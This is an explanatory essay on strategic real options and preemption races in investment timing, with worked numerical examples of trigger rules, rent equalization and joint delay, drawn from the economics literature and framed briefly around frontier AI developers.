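# Preemption races and the option to wait: strategic real options and their application to frontier AI developers

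## What waiting is worth to a firm without rivals

A real option is the right, but not the obligation, to make a business investment at a time the holder chooses. An oil company with an undeveloped lease and the owner of an empty building plot both hold real options. Economists use real options theory to work out what these rights are worth and when to use them. The early theory dealt with one firm deciding by itself. Strategic real options theory adds rivals who can take the same opportunity. Economists use it to study how much of the value of waiting remains when each firm has to fear preemption, meaning that a rival invests first. Chevalier-Roignant, Flath and colleagues (2010), in *Strategic investment under uncertainty*, date this combination of real options theory and game theory to the early 1990s. It has since been applied to property development, patent races and the adoption of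 new technology. Companies that build the most capable AI models face a similar choice. Each could advance more slowly and learn more before its next step, but a competitor might not slow down.

The theory of rivalry builds on a result about a firm that has no rivals.

### Why a positive net present value is not enough

A sunk cost is money that a firm cannot recover once it is spent. Most large investments are at least partly sunk. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, gives the example of a steel plant, which is useful only for making steel. If demand for steel falls, the plant loses value, and selling it to another steel company recovers little because that company faces the same weak demand. Even office equipment and computers, which any industry can use, resell for well below their purchase price.

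Business schools usually teach students that a firm should invest if the net present value (NPV) is positive. NPV is the investment's expected future profits, discounted to today, minus its cost. This rule is correct for a now-or-never decision, but wrong when the cost can't be recovered and the firm could also decide later.

Pindyck shows the error with a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever, at no running cost. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to $150 or to $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10 percent, the expected revenue from building now has a present value of $1,100, so the NPV is $300 and the textbook rule is to build. But if the firm waits a year and builds only if the price has gone up, the NPV is $386. The $86 difference is the option value of waiting, which is what the firm gains from being able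 to postpone the decision.

If the price rises, building at once earns $800 in present value and building a year later earns $773. Waiting therefore costs the firm $27, which is the year's revenue it gives up less the interest it saves by paying later. If the price falls, building at once loses $200, while a firm that waited loses nothing because it doesn't build.

Waiting is not always best. In the same example, the firm should build immediately if the factory costs less than $642 or if the probability of a price rise is above 0.88. McDonald and Siegel (1982) point out in *The Value of Waiting to Invest* that waiting would have no value if the firm could always get its money back. They also explain where the textbook rule fails. Investing today and investing next year are mutually exclusive projects, so the firm should choose the one with the higher NPV, which need not be the first to turn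 positive. Pindyck makes the same point in terms of cost. A firm that invests gives up its option to wait, so the project's cost should include that option's value. The widget factory therefore costs $800 plus $386, or $1,186, which is more than the $1,100 it is worth.

Environmental economists reached a similar idea in the 1970s, when they asked whether to clear a forest whose ecological value nobody yet knew. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on this work, lists three ingredients: uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. Waiting does not always provide that chance. In a study of projects with uncertain costs, Pindyck notes that a firm can follow the prices of labor and materials without investing, but can resolve technical uncertainty, about how much time and effort the project will take, only by doing the work. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*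 gives the general condition that a firm should invest only when the cost of deferring exceeds the expected value of the information gained by waiting.

### The trigger rule

Real prices do not move once and then stop. The standard models therefore let demand change continuously, and nearly all of them use a process called geometric Brownian motion. Over each short interval demand grows by a steady percentage, plus or minus a random percentage, and the random part is independent of everything that happened before. In symbols,

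dY = µY dt + σY dω

where Y is the level of demand, µ is its expected growth rate, σ is its volatility, dt is a short stretch of time and dω is a random shock with mean zero and variance dt. Because the shocks are proportional to Y, demand never becomes negative. Waiting under this process does not make the future any more predictable. The firm sees where demand has gone so far, while the road ahead stays as uncertain as before.

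The firm also knows µ and σ, which is a strong assumption. *An Irreversible Investment Problem with Incomplete Information about Profitability* (2025) relaxes it by considering an investor who does not know the growth rate. The profit level at which this investor should act then depends on current beliefs about growth.

With known parameters the solution is simple. Let V be the value of the finished project, which follows the same kind of process as demand, and let I be the sunk cost. Suppose the firm resolves to invest when V first reaches some level C. It will then gain C − I, at a date it cannot predict. McDonald and Siegel use the fact that a dollar payable at that date is worth (V/C)^β today, on average, where β is a number greater than 1 that depends on growth, volatility and the interest rate. The whole plan is therefore worth

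(C − I) × (V/C)^β

A higher C means a larger gain, later. Raising C by 1 percent cuts the discount factor by about β percent and increases the gain by about C/(C − I) percent. The best C is the one at which these two effects balance, and solving for it gives the trigger rule: invest when

V = β/(β − 1) × I

Since β is greater than 1, the multiple β/(β − 1) is also greater than 1. Chevalier-Roignant and colleagues read it as a required profitability index, the number of dollars of value that each dollar of cost must buy. The formula for β, with r as the discount rate, is

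β = [½σ² − µ + √((½σ² − µ)² + 2rσ²)] / σ²

The rule holds only if µ is smaller than r. Otherwise the project would gain value at least as fast as the firm discounts the future, and the firm would never have a reason to stop waiting.

McDonald and Siegel calculated that when the project's value has no expected growth and its variance σ² equals the interest rate, the multiple is exactly 2. So a firm facing a 2 percent interest rate and a volatility of about 14 percent a year, which is less than that of the stock market, should wait until the project is worth twice what it costs. Dixit and Pindyck's textbook, *Investment under Uncertainty*, later gave the first detailed exposition of this approach, and most papers since then start from it.

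### An example with numbers

Huisman, Kort and colleagues (2004), in *Strategic Investment under Uncertainty*, use a market that makes it easy to compare a lone firm with competing ones. Each firm can pay a sunk cost of I = 100 to produce one unit of output forever at no further cost. The price is Y(1 − Q/4), where Q is the number of active firms, so a single producer receives 0.75Y and two producers receive 0.5Y each. Y has expected growth of µ = 0.015 and volatility of σ = 0.1, and the discount rate is r = 0.05.

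For a firm that owns this opportunity alone, a revenue stream that starts at 0.75Y, grows at 1.5 percent and is discounted at 5 percent is worth 0.75Y/(0.05 − 0.015), or about 21.4Y. It covers the cost of 100 when Y = 4.67. At this break-even level, the NPV is zero and a firm following the textbook rule would invest.

Putting the parameters into the formula gives β = 2.317 and a multiple of 1.76. The sole owner should therefore wait until the project is worth 176, which happens at Y = 8.21. Below that level, the right to invest is worth 76 × (Y/8.21)^2.317. At break-even, where investing immediately would earn nothing on balance, the right is worth 20.5. At Y = 6, investing would gain the firm 28.6, but the right is worth 36.7, so waiting is better by about 8. This advantage falls to zero at Y = 8.21.

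Demand that starts at break-even takes 56 years on average to reach the trigger, although slow paths pull that average up and about half of all paths get there within 31 years. These figures come from illustrative parameters for a slow-growing market and are not forecasts.

Greater volatility raises the trigger:

| Volatility σ | β | Required value per unit of cost | Sole owner's trigger Y |
|---|---|---|---|
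| 0 (limit) | 3.333 | 1.43 | 6.67 |
| 0.1 | 2.317 | 1.76 | 8.21 |
| 0.2 | 1.711 | 2.41 | 11.23 |
| 0.3 | 1.439 | 3.28 | 15.30 |

As McDonald and Siegel explain, wider swings in a project's value add to the firm's possible gains without adding to its losses, because the firm does not invest after a bad surprise, however bad. It therefore gains by setting a higher trigger for investing. In the formula, higher volatility lowers β, so a higher trigger loses less value to discounting. Mason and Weeds (2009), in *Investment, Uncertainty and Pre-emption*, note that for a single firm the trigger increases without bound as uncertainty grows. These results all assume risk-neutral investors. McDonald and Siegel warn that if investors are risk-averse, and the project tends to do well when the whole market does, more volatility also raises the return they demand and can make the option worth less.

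The first row of the table shows that even with no uncertainty, the owner should wait past break-even, until Y = 6.67. At break-even the project brings in only 3.5 a year, while keeping the 100 in the bank earns 5. The NPV reaches zero there only because revenue will grow later, and the owner can have that later revenue without paying today. Growth and the interest on the delayed cost therefore account for more than half of the gap between 4.67 and 8.21, and volatility accounts for the rest. *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent* makes this split in general terms, between the value of new information and a postponement value that exists without uncertainty. Lange and Teulings (2021), in *Irreversible investment under predictable growth*, find an extreme version for land. If the owner of a plot can also choose the size of the building, fast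 enough predictable growth makes it optimal to leave the plot empty for as long as that growth lasts.

### Games and equilibria

A firm with rivals cannot choose its trigger by this calculation alone, because what it earns depends on what they do. Economists call such a situation a game. A strategy is a plan that gives a player's action in every situation that could arise. In investment models it is often just a trigger, such as "invest once Y reaches 8". A best reply is the strategy that earns a player the most, given the other players' strategies. An equilibrium (in full, a Nash equilibrium) is a set of strategies in which every player is playing a best reply, so no player could do better by changing only its own strategy.

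Suppose Y = 6 in the market above and two firms face a now-or-never choice. A firm that builds alone gains 28.6. If both build, the price is lower and each loses 14.3. Building is therefore a firm's best reply only when its rival stays out. There are two equilibria, each with one firm in the market, and the definition of equilibrium doesn't determine which one occurs.

Now suppose firm A chooses first and firm B second, and B announces that it will build no matter what. If A believes this, A stays out and B builds. This is an equilibrium, since A would lose money by entering against a rival certain to enter. But the announcement is a bluff, because once A had built, B would lose 14.3 by building too and would stay out instead. A subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out such bluffs by requiring every player's plan to be a best reply from each point of the game onward, including points the players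 never expect to reach. Economists usually find one by working backward from the last decision. Here B's best response to A's entry is to stay out, so A builds.

### The missing competitor

The sole owner's trigger of 8.21 applies only if nobody else can take the opportunity. McDonald and Siegel develop their model most fully for a "franchise monopolist", a firm protected from competition by a patent or trade secret. In Lange and Teulings's model, the landowner has an exclusive right to build.

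The single-firm model can include the risk of losing the opportunity as a fixed hazard rate, the probability per unit of time of losing it given that it has not yet been lost. McDonald and Siegel show that this works like a higher discount rate on the option. In the example, a 5 percent annual hazard of losing the right to build would lower the trigger from 8.21 to 6.47. Chevalier-Roignant and colleagues object that a fixed rate does not explain why competitors enter when they do. A competitor does the same calculation as the first firm, and its best time to invest depends on when it expects the first firm to move. Grenadier (2000), in *Option Exercise Games*, therefore treats the advice to wait beyond the first positive NPV as valid only when competitors have no access to the project. At Y = 6, the sole owner can turn down a gain of 28.6 for a plan worth 36.7 only because no other firm can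 build in the meantime.

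## How the fear of being second brings investment forward

Suppose two firms can enter the market in the running example instead of one. Neither has any revenue yet. As before, a firm alone in the market would earn 0.75Y, and two firms would earn 0.5Y each. If both planned to wait for the sole owner's trigger of 8.21, either could gain by entering at 8.20 and having the market to itself for a while. Its rival would then do better to enter at 8.19. How far this undercutting goes depends on what the firm that loses the race still gets.

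Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, answered this using a model without uncertainty. The cost of adopting a new technology falls over time in their model, so each firm has a reason to wait. Jennifer Reinganum had studied a similar problem in 1981, but her firms used open-loop strategies, meaning they committed to adoption dates in advance and did not react to their rivals. With the rival's date fixed, the first firm to adopt could safely choose the date it liked best. Fudenberg and Tirole used closed-loop strategies, which let firms react to each other, so the first adopter could no longer safely do this. As Steg (2015) explains in *Preemptive Investment under Uncertainty*, a firm that has sunk its money is in the market for good. The other firm would then face competition from its first day, so it delays its own investment.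 Both firms therefore want to move first.

Frank Smets added uncertain demand in a 1991 working paper about two firms that already earn revenue. Dixit and Pindyck simplified his model in their textbook by assuming that neither firm is active at the start, and the running example follows their version.

### Working backward from the second entrant

The last decision belongs to the follower, the firm that invests second. Once the leader is in the market nobody can preempt the follower, so it solves the sole owner's problem with a lower revenue. Its project is worth 0.5Y/0.035, or 14.3Y, and it should still wait until the project is worth 176. That happens at Y = 12.32. Below this trigger, the follower's position is worth

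F(Y) = 76 × (Y/12.32)^2.317

The leader earns 0.75Y from the start but knows that its revenue will drop to 0.5Y when demand reaches 12.32. Measured at that date, the drop costs it 0.25 × 12.32/0.035, or 88. The value of leading is therefore

L(Y) = 21.4Y − 100 − 88 × (Y/12.32)^2.317

If both firms invest at the same moment, each gets

M(Y) = 14.3Y − 100

| Demand Y | Leading, L | Following, F | Investing together, M |
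|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −3.8 | 9.4 | −28.6 |
| 6.26 | 15.9 | 15.9 | −10.5 |
| 8 | 39.1 | 27.9 | 14.3 |
| 10 | 60.0 | 46.9 | 42.9 |
| 12.32 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 |

A firm would rather follow than lead when demand is at Y = 5, but would rather lead at Y = 8. The preemption point, here 6.26, is the lowest level at which leading and following are worth the same. If a firm planned to lead at 7, its rival would do better to invest at 6.9 than to follow, and the same reasoning applies at every level above 6.26. Below 6.26, neither firm wants to lead. So one firm invests at 6.26 and the other at 12.32. Without the race, the first investment would come at 8.21. Demand in this slow market takes an average of 27 years to grow from 6.26 to 8.21, so the race brings the first investment forward by that much.

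Either firm may become the leader, and neither prefers one role to the other because both are worth 15.9. Fudenberg and Tirole called this rent equalization. They proved it for two firms and showed that it need not hold for more than two. Competition for the lead lowers the value of leading to that of following, but the follower gains nothing. If the leader had waited until 8.21, the follower would still enter at 12.32, and its position would still be worth 15.9.

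Steg proves that two firms with no revenue to lose cannot avoid this outcome. Firms that already earn revenue can sometimes avoid it by both delaying investment.

### Separating the cost of haste from the cost of a second entrant

Two competing firms earn less than one owner of both projects would, but racing causes only part of the difference. The rest would arise even if the firms invested in an orderly sequence. Comparing the total value of both projects at Y = 6.26 under three arrangements separates the two parts.

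| Arrangement | First investment at Y = | Second investment at Y = | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One owner of both projects | 8.21 | 24.63 | 43.8 |
| Two firms, leader and follower fixed in advance | 8.21 | 12.32 | 38.1 |
| Two firms, either can lead | 6.26 | 12.32 | 31.7 |

A single owner is slow to build the second project because it adds only 0.25Y. One project brings in 0.75Y, and two together bring in Y.

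When the roles are fixed in advance, the leader faces no rival until demand reaches 12.32, so it waits until 8.21 to invest, as a sole owner would. Its position is then worth 22.2 and the follower's 15.9, a total that is a little under 6 lower than with one owner. The loss arises because the follower counts the 0.5Y it will earn but ignores the 0.25Y it takes from the leader, and so enters at half the demand level that a single owner would choose for the second investment.

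Letting both firms compete for the lead reduces their combined profit by a little over 6 more. This loss, called rent dissipation, is profit they could have kept by not racing, and all of it comes out of the leader's 22.2.

The firms bear these losses, but buyers get the product decades sooner. Huisman and colleagues point out that early investment can be good for society when it costs little compared with what consumers gain, and bad when it is expensive.

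### Why some of the option value usually survives

The firms stop undercutting each other at Y = 6.26, although the leader would break even at Y = 5.23, even after allowing for the follower's later entry. At 5.23, a firm can have the follower's position, worth 10.4, by letting the other go first, so neither firm will lead until leading is worth at least as much as following.

Now suppose that the first firm to invest gets a patent on the whole market and the second gets nothing. Following is worth zero, so each firm prefers to lead whenever the gain from leading is positive. The leader faces no later entry, so its gain is 21.4Y − 100. Each firm tries to invest before the other, which brings investment forward until this gain is zero, at Y = 4.67. This is the break-even level of the NPV rule, so competition eliminates the sole owner's entire option value, which was 20.5 at that level of Y.

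Most markets lie between these cases. In this model, while nobody has invested and demand is below the preemption point, each firm's position is worth a fixed fraction of the sole owner's option. The fraction is the ratio of the follower's revenue to the single producer's revenue, raised to the power β. The next table varies the revenue of each of two competing firms and keeps a single producer's revenue at 0.75Y.

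| Revenue of each firm once both are in | Follower's trigger | Preemption point | Each firm's value as a share of the sole owner's option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75Y | 8.21 | 8.21 | 100% |
| 0.6Y | 10.26 | 6.89 | 60% |
| 0.5Y | 12.32 | 6.26 | 39% |
| 0.25Y | 24.63 | 5.21 | 8% |
| 0 | never enters | 4.67 | 0% |

In the top row, the firms do not affect each other's revenue, so neither has a reason to race. In the lower rows, the follower's option value falls faster than its expected revenue. A follower that expects a third of the single producer's revenue keeps only 8 percent of the option value, because it also has to wait much longer before entry is worth the cost.

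Mason and Weeds place patent races and natural monopolies near the bottom of this range, and conclude that investment in these cases should come close to following the NPV rule. They report that Ofcom, the British communications regulator, took a similar view in 2005. It accepted in principle that option values might matter when it estimated a company's cost of capital, but thought first-mover advantages would limit this to a few cases.

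Firms that already earn revenue can lose more than the option to wait, because the race also puts their existing profits at risk. *Real Options and Strategic Competition* (Boyer, Gravel and Lasserre, 2004) describes a 1998 model by Huisman and Kort in which two firms can adopt a new technology but do not know how long it will take to get it working. For reasonable parameter values, both firms would be better off if they agreed to keep the old technology forever.

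### When demand is already past the preemption point

So far demand has started low and risen to 6.26. But an opportunity can also appear when demand is already higher, for example when a government opens a market to competition. Suppose this happens at Y = 8, where leading is worth 39.1, following 27.9, and investing together 14.3. As in the now-or-never choice at Y = 6, each firm wants to invest only if the other does not, and nothing determines which one leads.

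Huisman and colleagues solve this with mixed strategies, in which each firm invests with some probability. They picture a game played in rounds that take no time. In each round both firms invest with probability α, and if neither does, they play again. A firm that invests gets L if the other holds off and M if it doesn't. A firm that keeps holding off will sooner or later be the follower and get F. For a firm to be willing to randomize, the two choices must be worth the same:

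(1 − α)L + αM = F, which gives α = (L − F)/(L − M)

At Y = 8 this gives α = 0.45. The chance that both firms invest in the same round is α/(2 − α), or about 29 percent (Huisman and colleagues print 0.28, but their formula gives 0.289). Otherwise one firm leads and the other follows, and each is equally likely to lead.

The risk of a collision rises with demand, from zero at the preemption point to 4 percent at Y = 6.5 and 62 percent at Y = 10. A collision at Y = 6.5 loses money, because two producers do not break even until Y = 7. By Y = 10 collisions are likely but cost little, since the follower would soon have entered anyway. Throughout this range, the risk of a collision cancels the whole advantage of leading, so a firm can expect no more than the follower's value, which is 27.9 at Y = 8.

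Huisman and colleagues use a 1973 result by John Harsanyi to explain how a firm's decision to invest can look random even though the firm does not choose at random. If each firm has a small private reason to like or dislike leading, it can follow a definite rule, such as investing only when its private gain is large enough. The decision looks random to its rival, which cannot see that reason.

Smets, like Dixit and Pindyck, avoided the problem by assuming that if both firms try to invest at the same moment, a coin toss makes one the leader and the other the follower. Collisions then never happen, and each firm's position at Y = 8 is worth the average of L and F, or 33.5, which is 5.6 more than without the assumption. The assumption can be reasonable. Hoppe and Lehmann-Grube, whom Huisman and colleagues cite, defend it with the example of a computer fair where two companies plan to announce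 a product. One press conference happens to come first, so the other company can still change its mind, but the defense would fail if both were at the same hour.

Talking beforehand would not obviously help. According to Huisman and colleagues, neither firm would accept the follower's role without payment, and the leader would have no reason to pay once it had invested. If the firms could make a binding agreement, they would not need the coin toss either, because the agreed leader could wait for its best moment to invest, which is 8.21 when initial demand is low.

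The danger of collision can also eliminate preemption. Delaney (2019), in *Symmetric equilibrium strategies in game theoretic real option models with incomplete information*, finds that this can happen when firms lack full information and lose little by investing together instead of leading alone. The firms then invest together or not at all.

### Why the follower has to threaten to lead

One firm invests at 6.26 and the other at 12.32, but a pair of plans to invest at those points would not be an equilibrium. If the follower planned to wait for 12.32 regardless, the leader could wait until 8.21. The leader invests at 6.26 only because the other firm would otherwise take the lead. Riedel and Steg (2014), in *Subgame-Perfect Equilibria in Stochastic Timing Games*, found that this threat was missing from several well-known papers, including Mason and Weeds's. In a correct equilibrium, both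 firms plan to invest at the preemption point or immediately after it, and one decides to wait for 12.32 only after the other has succeeded in investing first.

"Immediately after" has no meaning in continuous time, because there is always another moment between any two. Thijssen (2006), in *Non-Exclusive Real Options and the Principle of Rent-Equalisation*, deals with this problem by dividing time into two parts. Real time runs continuously, but at any instant it can pause for rounds of artificial time in which the firms settle who invests. These are the rounds that take no time in the example above. Thijssen also shows that rent equalization holds for a much wider class of random processes than geometric Brownian motion.

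The rounds go back to Fudenberg and Tirole, who used them to represent a game with separate periods as the periods become very short. *Symmetric equilibrium strategies in game theoretic real option models* (Thijssen, Huisman and Kort, 2012) extended the method to uncertain demand and showed that many papers had wrongly claimed that firms never invest together by mistake.

Riedel and Steg generalized the method. Subgame perfection requires a best reply from every point of the game onward, and they let those points be any stopping time, which is a moment that firms can recognize when it arrives, such as "the first time Y reaches 6.26". Calendar dates alone are not enough, because the date on which demand first reaches 6.26 is random and the chance that it falls at any particular instant is zero. A firm's strategy then consists of the probability that it will have invested by each moment and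 the α it uses at a moment when investment is certain to happen.

Below the preemption point, a firm gains more by waiting than by leading at once. The follower's value F(Y), once discounted, neither rises nor falls on average until demand reaches 12.32, so a plan to wait until demand reaches 6.26 and receive 15.9 there is worth F(Y) today. This is more than the firm would gain by leading immediately. The usual argument for waiting, that following is worth more than leading, is incomplete because a firm cannot follow a rival that does not move.

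### More uncertainty, with less effect on the leader

Volatility raises a sole owner's trigger without limit, but the leader's trigger under preemption depends on how two totals, L and F, compare, and volatility affects both. In the running example, the preemption point still rises with volatility. At a volatility of 0.3 it is 11.07, while the sole owner's trigger is 15.30.

Mason and Weeds show that the result changes if the leader keeps an advantage after the follower enters, for instance because it took the best location. The leader's trigger then has a ceiling. The follower's option becomes more valuable as volatility grows, but it can never be worth more than the follower's whole revenue stream. Once the leader's lasting extra revenue covers its investment, leading is better, however uncertain demand is. In one of their examples, the first firm loses a quarter of its revenue when the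 second enters, and the second earns half of what the first had earned alone. The leader in this market never waits beyond four times the break-even level.

Mason and Weeds also find cases in which more uncertainty makes the leader invest sooner. This can happen only if the follower's arrival benefits the leader, as it might when a second supplier makes customers trust a new kind of product. The leader then holds something like an option, because it gains if demand grows enough to bring in the follower. Higher volatility raises the value of both leading and following. If it raises the value of leading by more, the two become equal at a lower level of demand. A firm that chose its own best moment to invest would not behave like this, because it would weigh only the gain and cost of waiting a little longer. The effect is small, and the leader's trigger never dropped far below break-even in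 their calculations.

### Building into a falling market

All the races so far begin when demand rises, but a fall in demand can also start one. Grenadier showed this in 1996 with a model of two neighboring property owners, and Boyer and colleagues describe the model in detail. Each owner leases out an old building at a fixed rent. Either owner can replace theirs with a better one, which takes time to build and earns a rent that depends on demand. A new building also makes the neighbor's old one less attractive, which lowers its rent.

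Suppose demand is already above the follower's trigger. An owner who started to build would gain no lead, because the neighbor would start at once, and both would give up the rents from their old buildings. So they wait until demand is high enough that both want to build together. If demand instead falls to the follower's trigger, the neighbor would no longer respond immediately, and the first to build could expect to have the only new building for some time. Each owner fears that the other will take this lead, so both start building while demand is falling. Grenadier offered this as a rational explanation for construction booms that look like irrational overbuilding.

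Steg shows that Grenadier's equilibria exist only for some parameter values, and that the same model has other equilibria in which both owners do better. In a related model, where two firms already earn revenue and one has lower investment costs, Steg finds that the possibility of such a race can bring investment forward. When demand is above the range in which the firms would race, the firm with lower costs would like to wait for demand to rise further. But demand might fall into that range first, and the firm would then lose its chance to choose when to lead. It therefore invests earlier, often at a much lower level of demand than it would need if it had no rival to fear. In a market that only grows, demand could not fall back into that range, so the firm would not have this reason to invest early.

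## When rivals hold back together

Now suppose both firms already sell an older version of the product, and each can pay 100 to upgrade it. In an example from Huisman and colleagues, with the same growth, volatility and discount rate as before, each firm earns 0.25Y until one of them upgrades. A firm that upgrades alone earns 0.75Y, and its rival drops to 0.1Y because it loses customers to the better product. Once both have upgraded, each earns 0.5Y.

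The race is still an equilibrium. Leading and following are both worth 32.2 at Y = 6.99, so one firm upgrades there and the other waits until Y reaches 15.40. But both firms would be better off if the upgrade did not exist, because each could then keep earning 0.25Y forever and would be worth 50.0 at Y = 6.99.

These firms also have a second equilibrium, called joint delay. Both hold back, without any agreement, until demand reaches 24.63, and then they upgrade together. Some authors call this tacit collusion.

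### Why a new market has only the race

With these parameters, a firm should pay 100 to upgrade only when the revenue it gains is worth 176. If the firms upgrade together, each firm's revenue rises from 0.25Y to 0.5Y, a gain worth 176 when Y reaches 24.63. A follower gains more because the leader has already taken part of its revenue. Its revenue rises from 0.1Y to 0.5Y, so it upgrades sooner, when Y reaches 15.40.

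A firm considering breaking away from joint delay has to account for this response. It would have the better product to itself only until demand reached 15.40, when its rival would upgrade too, much earlier than under joint delay. *Coordination and Cooperation in Investment Timing with Externalities* (Billette de Villemeur, Ruble and Versaevel, 2011) compares the follower's early move to the punishment that can keep prices high when the same firms compete repeatedly. Here the punishment lasts only from the rival's early upgrade until demand reaches the level at which the rival would have upgraded anyway.

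Firms in a new market have no revenue to lose, so they face no such punishment. In the earlier example, a follower earns nothing before entering and 0.5Y afterwards, and so does each of two firms that enter together. Both cases have the same trigger, 12.32, so waiting together is worth as much as following. Above the preemption point, leading is worth more than either, so each firm would try to enter first instead of waiting.

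Billette de Villemeur and colleagues find joint delay in a new market if the first investor has to pay more than a later one, but in their example the difference must be at least 45 percent. With a difference that large, following is worth at least as much as leading at every level of demand, so the firms have no race to avoid by waiting.

### The test for joint delay

Joint delay is an equilibrium if waiting together is worth at least as much as leading at every demand level between the preemption point and the follower's trigger. Other levels don't matter: below this range neither firm wants to lead, and above it the rival would follow at once. In the example, the value of waiting together is

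J(Y) = 7.14Y + 76 × (Y/24.63)^2.317

The first term is the value of earning 0.25Y forever, and the second is the value of the option to upgrade at 24.63.

| Demand Y | Following | Leading | Waiting together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.99 | 32.2 | 32.2 | 54.1 |
| 9 | 47.6 | 61.2 | 71.7 |
| 12 | 76.9 | 95.4 | 100.1 |
| 15.40 | 119.9 | 119.9 | 135.5 |

Waiting together is worth more throughout, although the margin shrinks to 4.6 near Y = 11.7.

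The firms could also wait for a lower common trigger. Any level from about 17.1 to 24.63 passes the test, and 24.63 is the best for both. The firms don't have to agree on a trigger beforehand. Above 15.40, a firm follows as soon as its rival upgrades, so both upgrade at the lower of their two triggers.

When every investment costs the same, Billette de Villemeur and colleagues reduce the test to one line:

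β × u × v^β + w^β ≥ 1

Here u is the revenue the leader loses when the follower upgrades, divided by the revenue the follower gains. The second ratio, v, is the follower's gain divided by the leader's initial gain, and w is each firm's gain from upgrading together, divided by the leader's initial gain. In the example, u is 0.625, v is 0.8 and w is 0.5, and the left side is 1.06. For the new market in the earlier sections, the left side is 0.84, and it stays below 1 in any new market where a second producer lowers the first one's revenue.

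### How large a lead ends joint delay

The sunk cost does not appear in the test, so a higher cost delays investment in both kinds of equilibrium without favoring either. The result depends mainly on how much a firm earns while it leads. If the leader's revenue in the example were 0.8Y instead of 0.75Y, the left side would fall to 0.99 and the race would be the only equilibrium.

Dias and Teixeira (2003), in *Continuous-Time Option Games*, show the same effect with different numbers. Each firm earns 2Y before either invests and 2.5Y after both have invested. If only one has invested, it earns 4Y and its rival earns Y. Both can wait until Y = 5.29, three times the follower's trigger. If a lone investor earns 5Y instead of 4Y, joint delay is no longer an equilibrium.

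Dias and Teixeira took this model from Huisman and Kort's *Effects of Strategic Interactions on the Option Value of Waiting* (1999), which distinguishes three scenarios. In the first, the firms race, and in the second, they invest jointly. In the third, they race if uncertainty is low, but if it is high, joint delay becomes an equilibrium and is better for both firms.

All three appear in the upgrade example as the leader's revenue changes:

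| Leader's revenue | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| Up to about 0.78Y | Joint delay is possible at any volatility |
| About 0.78Y to 0.82Y | Joint delay is possible only if volatility is high enough |
| Above about 0.82Y | Only the race, at any volatility |

At 0.8Y, for instance, the firms must race when volatility is 0.1, but they can wait together until Y = 33.7 when it is 0.2. The bottom row illustrates Huisman and colleagues' general result that if the leader earns enough, the firms race no matter how uncertain demand is.

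Uncertainty favors waiting because more volatile demand is more likely to reach high levels within a given time, and the reward for holding back comes mostly at those levels. A firm that breaks away instead gains soon, while demand is still moderate.

Huisman and Kort also find that when rivals delay together, the option value of waiting is as large as a monopolist's. They add that in a race, investing can be optimal even when its net present value is negative. For example, the leader at Y = 6.99 invests even though its upgrade is worth 17.8 less than continuing to earn 0.25Y.

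### Research projects that may fail

Firms without current profits can still have something to lose. *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds 2000) studies two firms that can each pay a sunk cost to start a research project. The first to succeed gets a patent and the other gets nothing. Each active project succeeds at random, at a constant hazard rate however long it has been running. The patent's value also fluctuates, as demand does in the other models.

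Neither firm earns anything at the start, but each has an option to begin research. Once one firm starts its project, the other's option could become worthless any day, so the second firm has less reason to wait and starts earlier than it would if both were holding back. As in the upgrade example, expecting this response can deter a firm from going first. Weeds compares the firms to long-distance runners who stay in a pack until one of them starts to sprint near the end.

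Weeds also works out what the two firms would do if they planned their research together. They would start one project first and the other only once the patent had become more valuable. Rivals who delay jointly can't do this, because if one started its project, the other would start too. The following figures apply Weeds's formulas to a project that costs 100 and has a hazard rate of 0.01, or roughly a 1 percent chance of success each year. Growth and the discount rate are the same as before, but volatility is 0.3.

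| Arrangement | Patent value at first start | Patent value at second start |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 1,082 | 1,578 |
| Firms plan together | 1,604 | 2,029 |
| Joint delay | 1,803 | 1,803 |

A firm with no rivals would start at 1,475. Rivals that delay together start later than that, and later than cooperating firms would, so competition here delays the first project. It also makes the second project start too early, since cooperating firms would wait until 2,029 to start it.

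The same comparison complicates policy on research joint ventures. According to Weeds, competition authorities usually want evidence that a joint venture will do research that would not happen otherwise. But if the firms would otherwise race, a venture creates value by starting research later. It starts the first project sooner only if the firms would have held back together without the venture.

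Rivals delay together only when competition for the patent is fairly weak. Weeds finds joint delay more likely when patent values are volatile and when the hazard rate is low, because a firm with a slow project gains little from a head start. In the example above, lowering volatility to 0.2 is enough to rule out joint delay, so the firms race. As the hazard rate becomes very large, the race removes all the option value, as it did when the first investor's patent covered the whole market.

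### Firms that invest more than once

A firm in a growing market usually builds more than one plant. *A Dynamic Duopoly Investment Game under Uncertain Market Growth* (Boyer, Lasserre and Moreaux, 2010) models two firms that can add capacity in fixed-size units as often as they like. Between investments, each firm chooses how much to produce with the capacity it has.

As long as either firm has no capacity, a race is the only possible outcome. Once both have some, joint delay is also possible, subject to the same test as before. An industry can therefore race to build its first plants and later go through long pauses, which end when both firms build at once. In this model, such a wave of new plants follows a period in which the firms kept prices up by not building, though an outsider might mistake it for fierce competition. If adding capacity at both firms would lower both firms' profits,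 the joint delay that is best for them never ends.

Boyer and colleagues prove that higher volatility, faster growth and a lower discount rate all widen the range of markets in which joint delay is possible. The effect of the discount rate resembles the familiar result that patient players cooperate more easily in repeated games. In Weeds's calculations for the patent model, however, a higher discount rate makes joint delay more likely, which Weeds explains by the lower present value of a cost paid later. It is therefore unsafe to assume that patient firms are less likely to race.

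Joint delay is harder to sustain between firms of different sizes. The larger firm has more existing revenue to protect, so it prefers to wait longer, but the smaller firm will not wait until the date that would maximize their combined profit.

In *Preemption and Rent Dissipation with Multiple Investments*, Boyer, Lasserre and co-authors reach a stronger result in a related model, where firms compete on price. They find that if volatility is high or average growth is close to the interest rate, the only equilibrium is for both firms to invest together, at the date that is best for society. Under a broad range of realistic conditions, the firms in this model lose no profits to racing. The paper therefore questions how far to trust models in which each firm invests only once.

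### Which equilibrium to expect

In most of these models, passing the test makes joint delay possible, but a race is still possible too. If each firm expects the other to invest at the preemption point, both race, even though both would do better by waiting. Weeds calls this "attack as a means of defence" and considers it somewhat irrational.

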